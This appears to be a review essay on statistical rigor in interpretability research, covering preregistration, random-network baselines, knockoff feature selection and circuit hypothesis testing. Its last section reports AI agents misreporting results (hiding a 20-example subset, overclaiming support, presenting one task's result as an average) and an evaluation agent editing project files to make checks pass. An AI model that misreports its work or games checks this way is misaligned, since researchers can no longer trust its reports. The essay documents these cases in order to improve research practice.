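Other studies report failed predictions. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026), about language models that stop working after a merge, lists 14 predictions and the confidence in each. Seven held, four failed and three had mixed results. *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (2026) tested this geometric property in a Gemma model and found that active planes carry less of it. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026) has a separate category for predictions that nobody could score because a measurement or intervention was invalid, so these can't later count as successes. It also reserves three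 unevaluated training runs for a replication.

A sealed test still depends on choices made before it. *When Does Correction Become Repair?* (2026) opened its 548 sealed examples for Gemma 2 9B once, after using other data to choose where and how strongly to intervene. The paper calls this "legitimate" but "not blind". The result therefore applies to the chosen settings and doesn't show that other reasonable settings would work.

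Most of these studies keep their preregistrations in the researchers' own code repositories. *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026), a study of networks of language models, describes its preregistrations as local records rather than entries in a third-party registry. A hash can show that a file hasn't changed, but the owner of a repository can set false dates, so a date added by a public registry would be better evidence.

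### The case for preregistering experiments with AI agents

In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) argues that preregistration should become standard for experiments that use language models as participants, for example in economic games. These experiments study behaviour rather than internal mechanisms, but researchers have similar freedom to change the model, prompts, settings and scoring until they get the result they want.

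To show how much this freedom matters, Vaccaro tested whether language models show anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to move towards a number mentioned beforehand. The test covered 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, question and analysis. Some gave strong anchoring, some none, and some the opposite effect. A researcher could have picked three models from different companies that all showed anchoring and presented this as proof that the result was robust.

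Vaccaro's template asks researchers to record exact model versions, full prompts, the main outcome, the statistical test and the rules for excluding responses. They also have to disclose their pilot work, including how many prompts and models they tried. If they plan to adjust the experiment as they go, they write down the rule in advance, such as switching to harder questions if accuracy exceeds 90%.

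Horton and colleagues questioned the value of preregistering cheap experiments in 2023, writing that if an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be". On this view, anyone who doubts the result can run the experiment again. Vaccaro cites them and replies that low cost makes the problem worse, because a researcher can try hundreds of versions and publish one. Rerunning that version will reproduce the result without revealing the others. This is a good reply to the claim that rerunning the same experiment is enough. But cheap experiments also make it easier for other researchers to test a claim on new prompts and models, which can expose a fluke whether or not anyone preregistered the original.

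Researchers can also manipulate preregistration by exploring first and then registering only the version that worked. Vaccaro proposes that researchers disclose their pilot work. A dishonest researcher could lie about it, but a public record makes lying riskier. In interpretability, researchers could also test on material that didn't exist when they registered, such as text published afterwards.

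A third worry is that strict plans would discourage the unplanned exploration that produces many discoveries. Vaccaro replies that researchers can explore as much as they like if they label the results exploratory, and can then confirm a surprising finding in a preregistered follow-up. This fits interpretability well, because researchers need to look at examples before they have a hypothesis worth registering. The risk is that reviewers will treat exploratory work as second-rate. Preregistration also takes time and effort. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams cite a survey in which researchers recommended it overall but said it could cause stress and lengthen projects.

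Some critics point out that any single registered version of a test is arbitrary. Researchers can address this by registering a set of prompts and models and a rule for combining the results, then reporting every result.

The evidence that preregistration works comes mainly from psychology and related fields. According to Vaccaro, preregistered studies there tend to report smaller effects and more null results, as one would expect if they were less biased. But researchers may preregister different kinds of hypotheses, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of preregistration.

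### Comparing a network with a random one

A preregistered test needs a suitable baseline, and chance is often too weak a baseline. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard analyses found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the researchers had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests. The interpretability equivalent is a method that finds a convincing explanation in a network with random weights.

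The proposed test applies the same method to the trained network and to B randomised copies of it. If k of the copies score at least as well as the trained network, then

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

With 20 copies, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, so even this small number can give a significant result at the 0.05 level. Researchers don't need to retrain anything, and some kinds of randomisation take at most one extra run of the model.

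The paper applies the test to probes, which are simple classifiers or regressions that predict a property from a model's activations. Probes for whether a film review is positive or negative did much better than guessing at every layer of BERT, but they were not significantly better at any layer than probes on 100 randomised copies of the model. For parts of speech, only probes on BERT's middle layers did better than those on the randomised copies.

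BERT's other layers may still contain the information. A word like "terrible" reveals a lot about a review, and a random network can pass that on without computing anything useful. Comparing a trained network with a random one measures what training has added, and the result depends on which parts the researcher randomises. One test used Pythia-160M to predict the locations of places from their names. The researchers kept the trained word representations and randomised only the layers after them. The word representations alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. By the final layers, the trained model did clearly better than the randomised copies, which suggests that it builds on the geographic information already in the word representations.

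### Controlling false discoveries among features

A researcher who searches hundreds of features for ones related to, say, the sentiment of film reviews also needs to allow for lucky matches. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, tackled this with knockoffs, which are artificial decoys. Each decoy has the same statistical relationships with the other features as the original, but no link of its own to the outcome. A single model then tries to predict sentiment from features and decoys together, and each feature gets the score

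W = |weight of the feature| − |weight of its decoy|

A useless feature is as likely to lose to its decoy as to beat it. The number of strongly negative scores therefore indicates how many of the strongly positive ones are flukes. The method selects features with scores of at least t, where t is the lowest value for which

(1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number of features with W ≥ t) ≤ 0.1

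This procedure selected 129 of 512 SAE features in Pythia-70M. The target of 0.1 means that false discoveries should make up no more than 10% of the selection when averaged over many repetitions. It doesn't guarantee that at most 10% of these 129 are false, although Enkhbayar describes it that way.

Some of the other 383 features may have real links to sentiment that are too weak to reach the threshold, though Enkhbayar suggests these features are noise. The decoys also rely on a bell-curve approximation, which fits SAE features poorly because most features are zero on most inputs. Enkhbayar tested only the 512 most active of 32,768 features, so the test could have missed rare features linked to sentiment. Finally, a feature's link to a review's sentiment doesn't show that the model uses the feature.

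### Statistical tests and guarantees for circuits

For circuits, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned three common expectations into statistical tests:

- **Equivalence.** On random prompts for the task, the circuit should do better than the full model about half the time and worse about half the time.
- **Independence.** With the circuit ablated, the performance of what remains should be unrelated to the full model's performance.
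- **Minimality.** Removing any edge should matter more than removing an edge that the researchers had added to the circuit at random.

Shi and colleagues ran three tests, including independence and minimality, on six published circuits. The two that people had built into artificial models passed all three. A circuit for repeating earlier text passed independence and minimality, and one for completing Python documentation passed only minimality. The IOI and greater-than circuits failed all three. These circuits were still far better than random parts of the model, so they contain something real, but they are incomplete and include unnecessary edges. The researchers could remove 20% of the edges from two of the circuits with little effect.

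A pass can be weak evidence, because a circuit passes when the test finds no significant flaw, and a test on a small sample can miss a real one. The equivalence test also ignores the size of the errors. A circuit whose margin for the right answer is 6.5 on half the prompts and 1.5 on the rest would pass, although it is always 2.5 away from the full model's margin of 4.0. A circuit with a slightly higher margin than the model on every prompt would fail. The test prompts come from the dataset that defines the task, so if its template is narrow, the test covers only that narrow range of prompts.

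*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) addresses the separate problem that changing a few examples can change the circuit. The method repeatedly deletes a random part of the dataset, typically about 60%, and runs an existing circuit-finding algorithm on the rest. After 1,000 rounds, it keeps only the components that the algorithm selected almost every time.

The method comes with a mathematical guarantee that the components it has decided on will stay in or out if someone adds, removes or replaces up to r examples, where

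r = ln(1.5 − τ) / ln(p), rounded down

Here p is the chance of deleting each example and τ is the share of rounds that must agree. With the usual settings for images, p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, the formula gives 1.17, so the guarantee covers one change. Larger datasets allow larger guarantees, up to 59 changes. But if every photograph in a dataset shows a crocodile on land, a guarantee for one change provides almost no information about crocodiles in water.

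Anani and colleagues also tested the circuits on images and prompts unlike the ones used to find them. On three language tasks, including IOI, the new circuits had 2% to 80% fewer edges than ordinary ones and were at least as accurate. On a set of unusually difficult photographs, the new circuits for single object classes reached 94% accuracy, compared with 60% for ordinary circuits and 7% for the full model.

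A circuit that is right on 94% of images when the model is right on 7% can't be a faithful account of how the model handles them. Each circuit was tested only on images of its own class, so one that output "crocodile" for every image would have scored perfectly on crocodiles. Anani and colleagues also reported each method at the circuit size where its accuracy peaked, and chose the best settings for each language task. Fixing the size and settings before the test would have made the comparison more reliable.

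### Rerunning the research

Readers of a paper often can't tell which examples the researchers used. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) introduces MechEvalAgent, a system based on Claude Code that reads an interpretability project's report, runs its code and checks whether the two agree. The researchers tried it on 30 projects: ten replications of published work by an AI agent, ten studies of open-ended questions by an agent, and ten projects written by people.

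In one project, an agent studying how a model predicts acronyms reported a correlation of 0.66 without mentioning that its code had used only the first 20 examples. MechEvalAgent used the full data and happened to get a better result, 0.72. In another project, an agent claimed that its results "strongly" supported a circuit for IOI, although the circuit retained −4.2% of the model's performance.

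Overall, 93% of the projects had at least one reproducibility failure and 80% had at least one inconsistency or similar fault. These rates sound worse than they are, because a project was counted if it failed a single checklist item, and an item counted as failed if any of three runs failed it. Many of the failures were practical problems, such as missing software packages.

Human experts checked the same projects and found 87 faults. MechEvalAgent found 67 of these, plus 51 that the experts had missed. One of the 20 faults that only the experts caught was selective reporting: an agent had presented a neuron's result on a single translation task as the average over all tasks. The comparison is limited because the three experts also co-wrote the paper and each project had only one expert reviewer. MechEvalAgent sometimes edited a project's files to justify a pass, so Bai and colleagues restricted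 its access.

Rerunning code can show that a result came from 20 examples, but not whether the researcher tried other sets of 20 first. To find that out, readers need a record of the earlier attempts, such as the history of pilot work in Vaccaro's template.
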